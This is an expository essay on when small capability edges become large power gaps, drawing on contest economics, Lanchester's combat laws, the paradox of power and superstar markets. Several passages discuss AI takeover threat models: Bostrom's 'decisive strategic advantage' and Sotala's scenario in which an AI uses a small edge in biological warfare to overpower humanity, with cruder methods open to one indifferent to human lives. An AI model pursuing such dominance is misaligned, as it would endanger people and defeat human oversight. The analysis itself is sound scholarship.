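# When small capability edges become large power gaps, and when they do not

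## What it means for a capability edge to be amplified

Contests turn differences in ability into differences in reward. Often the two differences are about the same size, but sometimes a contestant who is barely better than a rival takes nearly everything. Economists model this conversion for patent races, lawsuits, election campaigns, sport and war. Writers on artificial intelligence ask whether it could let a developer or an AI system that is only slightly ahead end up in control.

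Two contestants, A and B, have capabilities that measure 105 and 100, and they compete for a prize worth 100. If they split the prize in proportion to capability, A gets about 51 and B about 49. Under a rule that favours the more capable contestant more strongly, A gets 62 and B 38, and under a very steep rule of this kind, A gets 92 and B 8. A is 5 per cent better than B in all three cases, and only the rule for dividing the prize differs.

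A's *capability edge* is how much better A performs than B on a stated scale: here 5 points, or a ratio of 1.05. The *power gap* between them is the difference in their ability to get what they want against opposition. The *amplification exponent*, k, links the ratio of their capabilities to the ratio of their outcomes:

outcome of A / outcome of B = (capability of A / capability of B)^k

| k | 1.05 to the power k | Split between A and B |
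|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 to 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 50.6 to 49.4 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 51 to 49 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 62 to 38 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 92 to 8 |

The contest amplifies the edge when k is above 1, keeps it proportional when k is 1, and damps it when k is below 1. To tell whether a lopsided result reflects amplification, one has to know the size of the edge, since a contestant who is 11.5 times as capable takes 92 per cent even when k is 1.

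The formula comes from the economics of lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took it from Gordon Tullock's work and applied it to combat, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. His version compares each side's effort, meaning the money or troops it commits, and treats both sides' resources as equally effective. He notes that one could multiply each side's effort by a coefficient for effectiveness. If the efforts are equal and the coefficients differ, his rule becomes the formula above.

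That substitution is an assumption that affects the result. *Contest Functions*, a survey of such formulas by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, also describes a version in which the coefficient multiplies the odds after the exponent has been applied to effort. Suppose both sides spend the same and the exponent is 10. A's 5 per cent edge then gives it odds of 62 to 38 if the edge works like extra effort, but 51 to 49 if it works like a small bias in the judge. So even good evidence that the odds respond steeply to spending does not show that they respond steeply to capability.

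In a one-off contest, the exponent k mostly reflects the role of luck. One derivation that Jia and colleagues review multiplies each side's effort by a random factor and gives victory to the larger product. If capability replaces effort, B beats A only when B's luck is more than 5 per cent better than A's. When luck varies widely, k is close to zero and the contest is nearly a lottery, with B winning almost half the time. As the variation in luck shrinks towards nothing, k grows without limit and B's chance of winning falls to zero.

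### Why the scale matters

Subtracting the same amount from both ratings changes the exponent without changing anything about the contest. If we subtract 50, A has 55 and B has 50, a ratio of 1.1, and the same 62-to-38 split implies an exponent of about 5 instead of 10. If we subtract 90 instead, the ratings are 15 and 10 and the exponent is about 1.2.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes ratio scales from interval scales. On a ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration, zero means none of the thing, and the only harmless change is to multiply every value by a constant. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, people chose the zero for convenience. Differences between values are still meaningful, but Stevens calls it "meaningless" to say that one value is some proportion greater than another. If one can add a constant to every value without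 making the scale less useful, it is not a ratio scale. An amplification exponent takes a ratio as its input, so it is meaningful only on a ratio scale.

Even among scales that pass the test, the exponent depends on which one is used, so anyone who quotes an exponent has to name the scale. Diameter and area, for example, are both ratio scales, but a telescope mirror 5 per cent wider than another has about 10 per cent more area. Because area grows as the square of diameter, an outcome proportional to the 10th power of diameter is proportional to the 5th power of area.

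The best-known composite scores for AI models fail the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the raw scores so that two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. According to the index's documentation, absolute values mean nothing on their own, but a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

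Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.48 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.71. The gap is better expressed as 0.77 points than as a percentage, because the percentage depends on where Epoch anchors its scale. Epoch set GPT-5 at 150, which makes Claude Fable 5's score half a per cent higher, but if it had set GPT-5 at 0, the score would be 6.6 per cent higher. Even the order of the two models is in doubt, because their uncertainty ranges (159.33 to 165.76 for Claude Fable 5 and 158.95 to 164.88 for GPT-5.5 Pro) overlap heavily.

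Converting index points into task lengths gives a real ratio. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that rate still held, 0.77 points would mean tasks about 11 per cent longer. Hours have a true zero, so an exponent could apply to that 11 per cent. The same edge can look negligible in index points and respectable in hours, so "slightly better" is an incomplete description without a unit.

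A different rule is also available for scales without a true zero. Hirshleifer proposed that success might depend on the difference between the two sides, along an S-shaped curve. With the sensitivity he uses in his worked examples, 0.04 per point, a lead of 105 to 100 gives a split of 55 to 45, and so does a lead of 1,005 to 1,000. The ratio rule with an exponent of 10 gives 62 to 38 for the first pair and only 51 to 49 for the second. If both contestants in the first pair double their scores, to 210 and 200, the ratio rule keeps the split at 62 to 38, while the difference rule widens it from 55 to 45 to 60 to 40.

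The two rules are more closely related than these numbers suggest, since Jia and colleagues point out that taking logarithms converts one into the other. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both from axioms, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Which rule fits a given contest depends on whether proportional or absolute leads matter in it.

### Share, profit and power

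The "outcome" in the formula can stand for several things, and arguments about small edges often slide from one to another.

Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, distinguish contests in which the split gives each side's share of a prize, such as a pot of public funds, from winner-take-all contests, in which it gives each side's chance of getting the whole prize. If A and B compete for one indivisible prize at odds of 51 to 49, one of them ends up with everything, even though k is 1. The gap is total because the prize can't be divided, and who wins is mostly luck, since B would win nearly half the time if the contest were repeated.

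Profit is a competitor's share of the prize minus what it spent to win that share. Suppose A is 5 per cent more capable than B, they divide a prize of 100 about 51 to 49, and each has spent 45 to compete. A keeps about 6 and B about 4, so A's profit is roughly 60 per cent higher, even though the split of the prize did not amplify its edge in capability. A large gap in shares can also leave only a small gap in profit. If A has to spend 85 to win 92 while B spends 2 to win 8, their profits are 7 and 6.

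Hirshleifer works through a case in which two equally effective contestants end up with unequal shares of a prize and even more unequal profits. One values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing. Their shares are 93.3 and 6.7 per cent, a ratio of 14 to 1, and their profits are 307.4 and 6.7, a ratio of 46 to 1. An observer who saw only these results might well infer a large gap in skill, but one contestant simply valued the prize more and spent more to win it.

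Turning wealth into power is harder still, because opponents need not follow the rules under which the wealth was earned. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion led by KatjaGrace (2014) of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, participants argued over how productive a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them, diegocaleiro, thought a 10,000-fold increase was too strict a requirement, since a project might need to master only a small, well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's.

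He assumes that those with the guns will stay ahead in the use of force, but allows that this might not hold if capabilities jump fast enough to take the world by surprise. Without such a jump, a firm can hold 92 per cent of a market and still be subject to court orders.

A contestant with little wealth may also be dangerous. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argues that where attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough for an AI to overpower humanity. He bases this on a scenario, not on measurements. He adds that an AI that depends on human-run power stations would gain little by killing the people who run them, so it would also need the means to rebuild, which makes the required edge larger. He also notes that an AI with no concern for human lives could use cruder methods than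 one that wanted to spare them, so the edge an AI needs depends partly on its goals.

### One contest or many

The exponent describes a single contest, but large gaps can also build up over many contests, even if no single contest amplifies the edge. Suppose A and B start level, and A's capability relative to B's rises by 5 per cent each round. After 50 rounds the ratio is 11.5, and A takes 92 per cent of the next prize under a plain proportional rule. An exponent of 50 produces the same split from a 5 per cent edge in a single contest.

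The arithmetic is identical, but 50 rounds give B time to imitate A, find allies or change the terms of the contest, while a single steep contest may give B no second chance. Amplification over many rounds also requires A's gains to carry forward from one round to the next, because otherwise a 51-to-49 split repeated 50 times is still 51 to 49.

### The extreme case

The most extreme power gap is what Bostrom, in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), named a *decisive strategic advantage*. In the wording Sotala quotes, this is superiority, in technology and otherwise, sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition specifies the outcome but not how large a capability edge is needed to reach it.

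EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on circumstances, since one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future counter-attack.

Historical cases are hard to judge against such a definition. In a discussion led by KatjaGrace, one participant proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a handful of bombs would not have crippled it even if the aircraft got through. A second proposed case was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men, but others objected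 that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the outcome. These are forum comments, and no one can test the claims about 1945, but they show how easily people credit a technological edge with a result that also needed luck, allies or an unprepared opponent. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, no small group inside the country could easily have done so.

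### What pushes the exponent up or down

Several conditions favour the contestant who is slightly ahead. An exclusive prize leaves the runner-up with nothing. In direct conflict, the stronger side can destroy the weaker side's strength. When a product costs almost nothing to copy, the best producer can serve everyone, and customers have little reason to choose a worse product. Switching costs, meaning what a user loses by changing supplier, can keep those customers after the product stops being the best. Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, so an early lead in users attracts more of them. Tasks with many steps that must all succeed magnify small differences in reliability. A lead can also reinforce itself, growing faster as it gets larger.

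Other conditions help the weaker contestant. Saturation occurs when more capability hardly improves the result, as on a test where both sides already score near the maximum. Trade lets weaker parties earn an income from whatever they do comparatively well. Diffusion gives rivals the leader's knowledge through imitation, leaks or independent discovery. Bottlenecks, such as a scarce material or a slow experiment, limit the leader's pace regardless of its extra capability.

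## Exclusive prizes and direct conflict

A good is *rivalrous* if one party's having it keeps others from having it. Farmland and a customer's money are rivalrous, but contestants can still divide them. An *exclusive prize* goes entirely to one contestant, and nobody can share or reproduce it. In *direct conflict*, each side tries to destroy or seize what the other uses to compete. Direct conflict can occur without an exclusive prize, and contestants can compete for an exclusive prize without direct conflict.

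A prize can be exclusive without direct conflict, and direct conflict can occur over a prize that can be divided. Any number of firms could use the same invention at once, but patent law gives the right to one of them, so a laboratory that finishes a week late gets nothing even though no one has attacked it. In a war over farmland, the armies can stop at any line on the map, and Dickson et al. count land conflict among the contests that divide a prize into shares.

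| | Nobody attacks the rival | The sides attack each other |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive prize | Patent race | Civil war over a throne |
| Divisible prize | Shops selling to the same town | Border war over farmland |

Contestants can sometimes pursue the same prize with or without direct conflict. *Vote or fight* models two parties that want political power. It assumes that power is hard to divide and that one party must ultimately win. The parties can measure their strength by voting or by fighting. The prize is exclusive in both cases, but a party that loses an election keeps its supporters and can stand again.

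### When only rank counts

The winner of an exclusive prize gets the same reward whatever the margin of victory. A patent is worth the same to a firm that beat its rival by a day as to one that won by a year. Mating among elephant seals comes close to this. According to the National Observer, 95 per cent of males never sire a pup, while a small handful of dominant males sire a great many. We can infer little from those figures about how much stronger the dominant males are, because a slightly stronger male could sire just as many.

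Luck also affects who comes first. Suppose A's capability is 1 point higher than B's, and each contestant's performance is its capability plus independent noise from a normal distribution. A wins unless B's noise exceeds A's by more than 1 point. If each contestant's noise has standard deviation s, the difference between the two has standard deviation 1.41s, and the ratio of A's 1-point edge to 1.41s determines its chance of winning.

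| Standard deviation of each side's noise | A's chance of winning | A's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 12 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | over 400 to 1 |

A's edge is 1 point in every row. Halving the noise helps A as much as doubling its edge, so less noise can turn a negligible advantage into a large one even if neither contestant improves. A sealed auction is nearly noise-free, because a bid one penny higher wins the whole lot.

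The strongest contestant is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, note that the ratio rule for contests extends naturally to any number of parties. If A has a capability of 105 and faces nine rivals at 100, its chance of winning the prize is 10 per cent with an exponent of 1, 15 per cent with an exponent of 10 and 56 per cent with an exponent of 50. With an exponent of 50 and only one rival, its chance would be 92 per cent. A is the most likely winner in every case, but when it has nine rivals, one of them will probably win unless the exponent is very high.

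### Many small rounds

Repetition can remove much of the luck if losses carry over from one round to the next. The standard model is the gambler's ruin, in which A and B each start with a stock of units, the loser of each round gives one unit to the winner, and play continues until one of them has none left.

Let A win each round with probability p and lose it with probability q, and write W(i) for A's chance of ending up with everything when it holds i of the N units in play. After the next round A will hold either one unit more or one unit less, so

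W(i) = p × W(i + 1) + q × W(i − 1).

Since p and q add up to 1, this rearranges to

W(i + 1) − W(i) = (q/p) × [W(i) − W(i − 1)].

Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to A's chance as the unit before it. A player with nothing has no chance and a player with everything has already won, so W(0) = 0 and W(N) = 1. Adding up the steps between those two points gives

W(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

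When both sides start with n units, the formula reduces to a simple statement about odds:

A's chance overall / B's chance overall = (p/q)^n.

This has the same form as the amplification formula, but the odds of winning a single round replace the ratio of capabilities, and the starting stock is the exponent. The results below assume that A wins 51 per cent of rounds.

| Units each side starts with | A's chance of taking everything | Average number of rounds |
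|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99 |
| 50 | 88% | 1,900 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |

With large reserves, A is unlikely to run out through bad luck before its small edge adds up. If every round had a separate prize instead, the split would stay at 51 to 49.

Unequal reserves can easily outweigh such an edge. If A starts with 10 units and B with 50, A wins only 36 per cent of the time, although it is the better player in every round. But A doesn't need to match B's reserves. With 18 units, A has a slightly better than even chance against an opponent of unlimited wealth, because A will probably build up its reserves before a losing streak can ruin it.

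The weaker player does best by playing fewer rounds for larger stakes. If both players start with 10 units and B can persuade A to stake all of them at once, A's chance of winning falls from 60 per cent to 51. B's chances also improve if it learns during play, because the formula assumes that A's chance of winning each round stays at 51 per cent.

### Lanchester's laws

In the gambler's ruin, a player who is losing still has the same chance of winning the next round. In a battle, the losing side's chances often get worse as it loses soldiers, because it has fewer left to shoot back. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published equations for this effect in 1916. They describe two forces that wear each other down without reinforcements, and they lead to either a linear or a square law, depending on how the soldiers fight.

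The linear law applies where soldiers can engage only one opponent at a time, as in a narrow pass. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes it as a series of one-on-one duels under "ancient conditions". If 110 soldiers meet 100 of equal quality, each side wins half the duels, so when the smaller force has lost all 100 soldiers, the larger has also lost 100 and has 10 left.

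In symbols, let A and B be the numbers still fighting, and let a and b be the effectiveness of each soldier on the two sides. Then

rate of A's losses = b × A × B, and rate of B's losses = a × A × B.

Dividing one rate by the other cancels A × B, so A loses b soldiers for every a that B loses. Therefore aA − bB stays constant throughout the battle, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) also derives. The same equations describe artillery that fires blindly into an area, because the losses it causes depend on both the number of guns and the number of targets in the area.

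The square law applies where every soldier can aim at any enemy. A's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

rate of A's losses = b × B, and rate of B's losses = a × A.

Dividing again gives aA × dA = bB × dB, where dA and dB are small losses that A and B suffer together. Adding up these losses over the battle shows that aA² − bB² stays constant. With equal quality and starting forces of 110 and 100, the constant is 110² − 100² = 2,100. When B reaches zero, A has the square root of 2,100, or about 46, left.

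| B's soldiers left | A's soldiers left, linear law | A's soldiers left, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 50 | 60 | 68 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 | 46 |

A starts with 10 per cent more shooters, so under the square law B's soldiers initially die 10 per cent faster than A's. When B is down to 50 soldiers, A still has 68, and B's are dying 36 per cent faster. When B is down to 20, they are dying two and a half times as fast. A has lost 60 soldiers by then and loses only about 4 more before B is wiped out.

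With equal quality, the larger force always wins under both laws. Hirshleifer points out that this makes Lanchester's model the limiting case of the ratio rule as the rule's exponent goes to infinity. Because the two laws leave out luck, they can't be used to estimate how often a small edge wins, only the winner's losses, which matter a great deal if the winner has other enemies.

Under the linear law, a side's strength is the quality of its soldiers times their number, so a side can offset an enemy's 10 per cent advantage in numbers with soldiers who are 10 per cent better. Under the square law, strength is quality times the square of numbers, so offsetting the same advantage takes soldiers who are 21 per cent better. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that a force facing twice its numbers needs soldiers more than four times as effective as the enemy's to win. At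 exactly four times, both forces dwindle towards nothing and neither wins.

The square law still magnifies an edge in quality, though less than the same edge in numbers. If two armies of 100 soldiers fight and army A's soldiers are 10 per cent more effective, about 9 of them survive under the linear law and about 30 under the square law. If A instead has 10 per cent more soldiers of equal quality, about 46 survive under the square law.

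### Whether real battles follow the laws

Specialists disagree about which law fits which battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to hand weapons and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* applies the square law to the Somme and Verdun in 1916. Artillery did much of the killing in both battles, so the first paper's classification would suggest the linear law instead.

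The equations have a discouraging record when tested against data. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* reports that researchers have applied them to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine, and that simulations of particular engagements diverged from what happened. It calls the results unsatisfactory and attributes them to the many chance events in combat. Another likely cause is that the basic equations leave out reinforcements.

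Casualty figures may also fail to show which of the two laws holds. Suppose the forces stay close to 110 and 100 for a whole battle and each side loses as many soldiers per day as the other. The linear law fits these losses if the soldiers on both sides are equally good, and the square law fits them if the smaller side's soldiers are 10 per cent better. The figures can distinguish the laws only if the ratio of forces shifts a good deal during the battle, and a general who sees it shifting the wrong way has good reason to withdraw before it shifts far. The contrast between 46 survivors and 10 is therefore better evidence of how concentrated fire could matter than of how many soldiers would be lost in a given battle.

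Some evidence supports a looser claim, that small differences matter most when the sides are nearly level. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. In Dupuy's curves, the return on extra force starts to diminish near the point where the forces are equal. The turning point is slightly to one side of equality, which Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units. But this is one study of one war, and in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of the functions that economists use to model conflict, so any figure for the steepness of a real conflict is an assumption.

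### Refuges, fatigue and surrender

Hirshleifer thought the ratio rule suits combat only under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and sustained fighting effort. He preferred the rule based on the difference between the two sides' efforts when there are refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted.

Under the ratio rule, a side that commits nothing loses everything to even the smallest opposing force. Under the difference rule, with Hirshleifer's sensitivity of 0.04 per point, a side that commits nothing against 100 units of effort keeps about 2 per cent. He argues that the loser can expect to keep something because a victor has to find and extract the spoils even when nobody resists.

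Peace can also last under the difference rule but not under the ratio rule. If neither side is armed and the ratio rule holds, the first to raise a single soldier captures the whole prize, so someone always will. Under the difference rule, suppose the prize is worth 100 and both sides are unarmed. The first unit of effort uses up 1 of a side's resources and adds only about 1 to its expected winnings, so neither side gains by arming, and each keeps 50. When losers can find refuge and victors tire, a small edge therefore wins less, and there is less incentive to use it.

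### The paradox of power

Lanchester took the size of each army as given. Economists usually let each side choose how much to devote to fighting, and that choice can cancel an edge. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to devote a larger share of their resources to fighting.

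Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out a simple version. Each side divides its resources between producing goods and buying arms. All the goods go into a common pot, which the two sides either divide or fight over. The ratio of their arms, raised to a power m, determines their shares if they divide the pot and their chances of winning all of it if they fight. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the conflict, or how strongly the outcome responds to the difference in effort. It differs from the amplification exponent k, which links what each side started with to what it ends up with.

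Suppose A has resources of 105, B has 100, and m is 1. Each side does best by spending 51.25 on arms. A then produces 53.75 and B produces 48.75, which makes a pot of 102.5. Since their arms are equal, each takes half the pot, or 51.25. A's 5 per cent edge has disappeared, so k is 0.

The reason is that both sides face the same trade-off when they buy arms. One more unit raises the buyer's share of the common pot by an amount that depends only on the two stocks of arms, and it shrinks the pot by one unit, whichever side buys it. A and B therefore stop at the same level of arms, even though A started with more resources. To reach that level, B spends 51 per cent of its resources and A spends 49 per cent.

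The equality lasts only as long as B can match A's spending. At a decisiveness of 1, B can do so until A is three times as rich. According to Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Hirshleifer called full equality the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, the richer side ends up ahead, but by less than it started. If A has 500 and B has 100, B puts everything into arms and A spends about 145. A then takes 59 per cent of the pot, so a fivefold edge in resources becomes an edge of 1.45 to 1 in income.

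Equality no longer holds once A's resources are more than (m + 2)/m times B's, so with greater decisiveness (a higher m), a smaller resource advantage is enough to end it. In the table, A has resources of 200 and B has 100.

| Decisiveness, m | A's arms | B's arms | Goods left in the pot | A's income | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
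| 4 | 117 | 100 | 83 | 54 | 29 |
| 10 | 119 | 100 | 81 | 69 | 12 |

At a decisiveness of 4, A's income is 1.9 times B's, still below A's initial 2-to-1 advantage. At a decisiveness of 10, it is 5.8 times B's. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness is high enough. In this example, the threshold is about 4.3.

The threshold is far higher when the edge is small. With resources of 105 and 100, incomes stay equal until decisiveness reaches 40. At a decisiveness of 10, the two sides would split the prize 62 to 38 if both put all their resources into fighting, but they split it evenly when they can choose how hard to fight.

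An edge in fighting skill helps little more than an edge in resources. Suppose the two sides have equal resources, but each unit of A's arms is worth 5 per cent more. As long as B has enough resources to respond, A buys fewer arms, and the odds in A's favour are 1.05 to the power m/(m + 1), where m is the decisiveness of the conflict. The exponent is always below 1, so the odds stay below 1.05 to 1. At a decisiveness of 10, A gets about 51 per cent.

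An edge in production can backfire. If A turns resources into goods twice as efficiently as B, A gives up twice as much output as B for every unit it diverts into arms. With equal resources and a decisiveness of 1, A therefore produces fewer arms, and it gets 41 per cent of the pot while B gets 59. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude more generally that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises.

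These results depend on the strong assumptions that everything either side produces can be captured and that both sides choose their arms simultaneously, each taking the other's choice as given. Incomes also may not be equal if the two sides' contributions to production complement each other. The historical examples that Caruso quotes from Hirshleifer, including the Vietnam War and poor nomads who preyed on rich cities, show that weaker parties sometimes do well, but not how often, since one could also list rich states that conquered poor ones.

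The laggard doesn't try harder in every kind of contest. In the economist Rasmusen's model of an innovation race, the leader exerts more effort than the follower, and both exert more when they are level. One possible reason this differs from the paradox of power is that a follower in such a race can't seize what the leader has produced. The paradox arises in contests where fighting gives the poor access to the wealth of the rich.

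### When the winnings pay for the next fight

In many conflicts the prize is a means of fighting. Captured land feeds soldiers, and a gang that takes over a district can hire more men with the proceeds. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer 2009, reprinted from a 1995 article) opens with such cases, including struggles between states for the world's resources, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, and fights between miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush. The question is whether the rivals can each keep producing and fighting indefinitely, or whether one comes to dominate.

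*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) reports that the standoff in Hirshleifer's model breaks down abruptly once decisiveness passes a critical value above 1, or when a side's income no longer covers what it needs.

A simple calculation shows why a decisiveness of 1 is a natural dividing line. Suppose A and B hold territory in the ratio 1.05 to 1. Each commits the same fraction of its holdings to the fight, and the fight redivides all the territory by the ratio rule. With a decisiveness of 1, the ratio stays the same. With a decisiveness of 2, each round squares the ratio, so after six rounds it is 1.05 to the 64th power, or about 23 to 1. With a decisiveness of one half, the ratio shrinks each round and is soon barely distinguishable from equality.

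If A's forces are also 5 per cent more effective in every round, the territories still settle at a stable ratio as long as decisiveness (m) is below 1. That ratio is 1.05 to the power m/(1 − m), which is 1.05 to 1 at a decisiveness of 0.5, 1.55 to 1 at 0.9, and 125 to 1 at 0.99. The gap therefore becomes large only when decisiveness is close to 1.

B can offset A's lead if it can commit a larger fraction of its holdings than A does. When the ratio is 1.05 to 1 and the two forces are equally effective, committing a fraction 5 per cent larger than A's restores parity at any level of decisiveness. The poorer side has this incentive in the paradox of power, but B can't commit more than it has, so it becomes less able to compensate as A's lead grows. B may also need some minimum income to survive. In the contest between 200 and 100, a B that needed an income of 20 could survive at a decisiveness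 of 4 but not at 10.

Hausken drops the assumption that each side acts as one person and reaches the opposite conclusion about stability. Members of a group would rather let others do the fighting, and he finds that when the model includes this problem, the standoff can persist at a decisiveness well above 1, though it gradually becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. The threshold is therefore a better guide to conflicts between tightly run organisations than between loose groups.

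### Defenders

The calculations so far treat attack and defence alike. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that the defender usually, but not always, has an advantage, which can be represented by weighting each side's arms. Suppose the weights give a defender odds of 3 to 1 against an equally capable attacker. If the exponent on capability is 1, the attacker must be three times as capable to have an even chance. If the exponent is 10, it needs to be only 12 per cent more capable. A given defensive advantage is therefore much easier to overcome in a steep contest, though a 5 per cent edge is too small in both cases.

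Lanchester's equations suggest one source of the defenders' advantage. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* describes battles in which the attackers fire at an area while the defenders aim at individual attackers. As defenders die, fewer remain in the target area, so each attacker kills more slowly, while each surviving defender kills as quickly as before. If each attacker starts out killing at the same rate as each defender, the attackers need about 141 soldiers to break even against 100 defenders. They need about 447 if their fire starts out only a tenth as deadly, so 110 attackers would lose in either case.

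Better weapons may instead favour the attacker, by revealing hidden defenders or striking before they can respond. The advantage depends on the place and the technology, so a small general edge in capability may help a lot in one setting and not at all in another.

### Allies

As Garfinkel and Skaperdas spell out, the ratio rule assumes that the outcome between two parties depends only on their own arms and not on any third party's. This assumption fails when parties form alliances.

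Suppose A has 100 soldiers, B and C have 60 each, all the soldiers are equally effective, and the square law holds. If A fights B first, it wins with 80 soldiers left, then beats C and finishes with 53. If B and C fight together, their 120 soldiers destroy A with 66 left. A can therefore conquer both rivals, but only if it fights them one at a time. Under the linear law, A loses whether B and C fight separately or together. It would have 40 soldiers left after beating B and would then lose to C.

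A narrow victory can also leave the winner vulnerable to other rivals. In the battle of 110 against 100 under the square law, the 46 survivors would lose to a third force of 100 that had stayed out. A contestant that is slightly stronger than each of several rivals therefore has good reason to avoid the first fight, even though it would win.

The weaker parties may not combine in time. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook model the conditions under which a balance of power or collective security protects every state's sovereignty when nobody can enforce agreements between states. This protection is conditional partly because allies are also rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to make conflict less severe, but that members must settle how to divide what they win. As long as managing that dispute takes resources, an alliance of everyone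 is generally not the most efficient arrangement.

### The cost of winning

Fighting consumes much of what the sides are fighting over, so the gap in power between them can widen while both get poorer. In the contest where A started with resources of 200 and B with 100, A had its largest lead at a decisiveness of 10. Its income there was only 69, whereas it could have produced 200 in goods under an enforceable peace in which neither side armed.

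Conflict is expensive even between equals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas calculate the equilibrium for two identical contestants competing for a fixed prize. If the prize is worth 100 and decisiveness is 1, each spends 25 on arms and expects to win 50. Together they spend half the value of the prize, even if they never fight. Open war also destroys goods.

For these reasons rivals often prefer a settlement, and whether trade would be better still depends on what each can offer the other. But without an enforcer, each side has to stay armed to get good settlement terms. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo (2017) derive conditions under which the expense of staying armed makes fighting better than settling, even though both sides would prefer peace without arms.

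Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that a long time horizon can make war more attractive, because a victory may change the two sides' positions for years. Suppose the prize of 100 is available every year. Under an armed settlement, each side gets half the prize and spends 25 on arms, so it nets 25 a year. Now suppose they fight once, the war destroys the whole of the first year's prize, and the winner then gets 100 a year with no need for arms. In the first year, each side is 50 worse off than if it had settled. In every later year, an even chance of having won the 100 is worth 50 on average, which is 25 more than the settlement. On average, two later years make up for the first-year loss, even for a side with no edge, and a side with a small edge has slightly more reason to start the war.

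That calculation holds only if victory is final and leaves the winner safe. It fails if the winner has to stay armed against third parties, if the loser can rebuild, or if the loser can inflict ruinous damage before losing, as in nuclear deterrence. It also includes only average income, and a contestant that cares about surviving may refuse an even chance of elimination whatever it stands to gain.

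## Copying a good product at almost no cost

A contestant can take a whole market without attacking anyone if it can copy its product cheaply enough to supply every buyer. The economist Sherwin Rosen used this idea in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) to explain why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. His explanation requires one condition about buyers and one about production.

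### Rosen's two conditions

Rosen's first condition is that buyers do not accept several poor performances in place of one good one. Bricklaying fails this condition because a builder can replace faster workers with a larger number of slower ones. If one bricklayer lays 105 bricks an hour and the others lay 100, 21 of the slower workers can do the work of 20 of the faster ones, so a faster worker can't charge more than 5 per cent extra. In his lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) gives doctors, entertainers and chief executives as examples of jobs where an employer can't combine many workers into one "super-worker". Pay in such jobs need not be proportional to skill.

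Rosen modelled this by giving buyers a fixed cost each time they consume something. An evening at a concert takes time and travel, however good the music is. Suppose a concert by A is worth 105 to a listener, a concert by B is worth 100, and the evening costs the listener 80 in time and travel. The listener will pay up to 25 for A's ticket and 20 for B's. In symbols,

ticket price = v × quality − s,

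where v is the going price of a unit of quality (here 1) and s is the fixed cost. A is 5 per cent better, but A's ticket sells for 25 per cent more.

The second condition is that one performer can serve a large audience at little extra cost. A higher ticket price then makes it worthwhile to serve more people, so the better performer has both a higher price and a larger audience. Let e be the percentage by which a performer expands its audience when the price rises by 1 per cent. The value of e is 0 when the hall is already full and rises as extra listeners become cheaper to serve. Revenue is price times audience, so A's revenue relative to B's is 1.25 to the power 1 + e.

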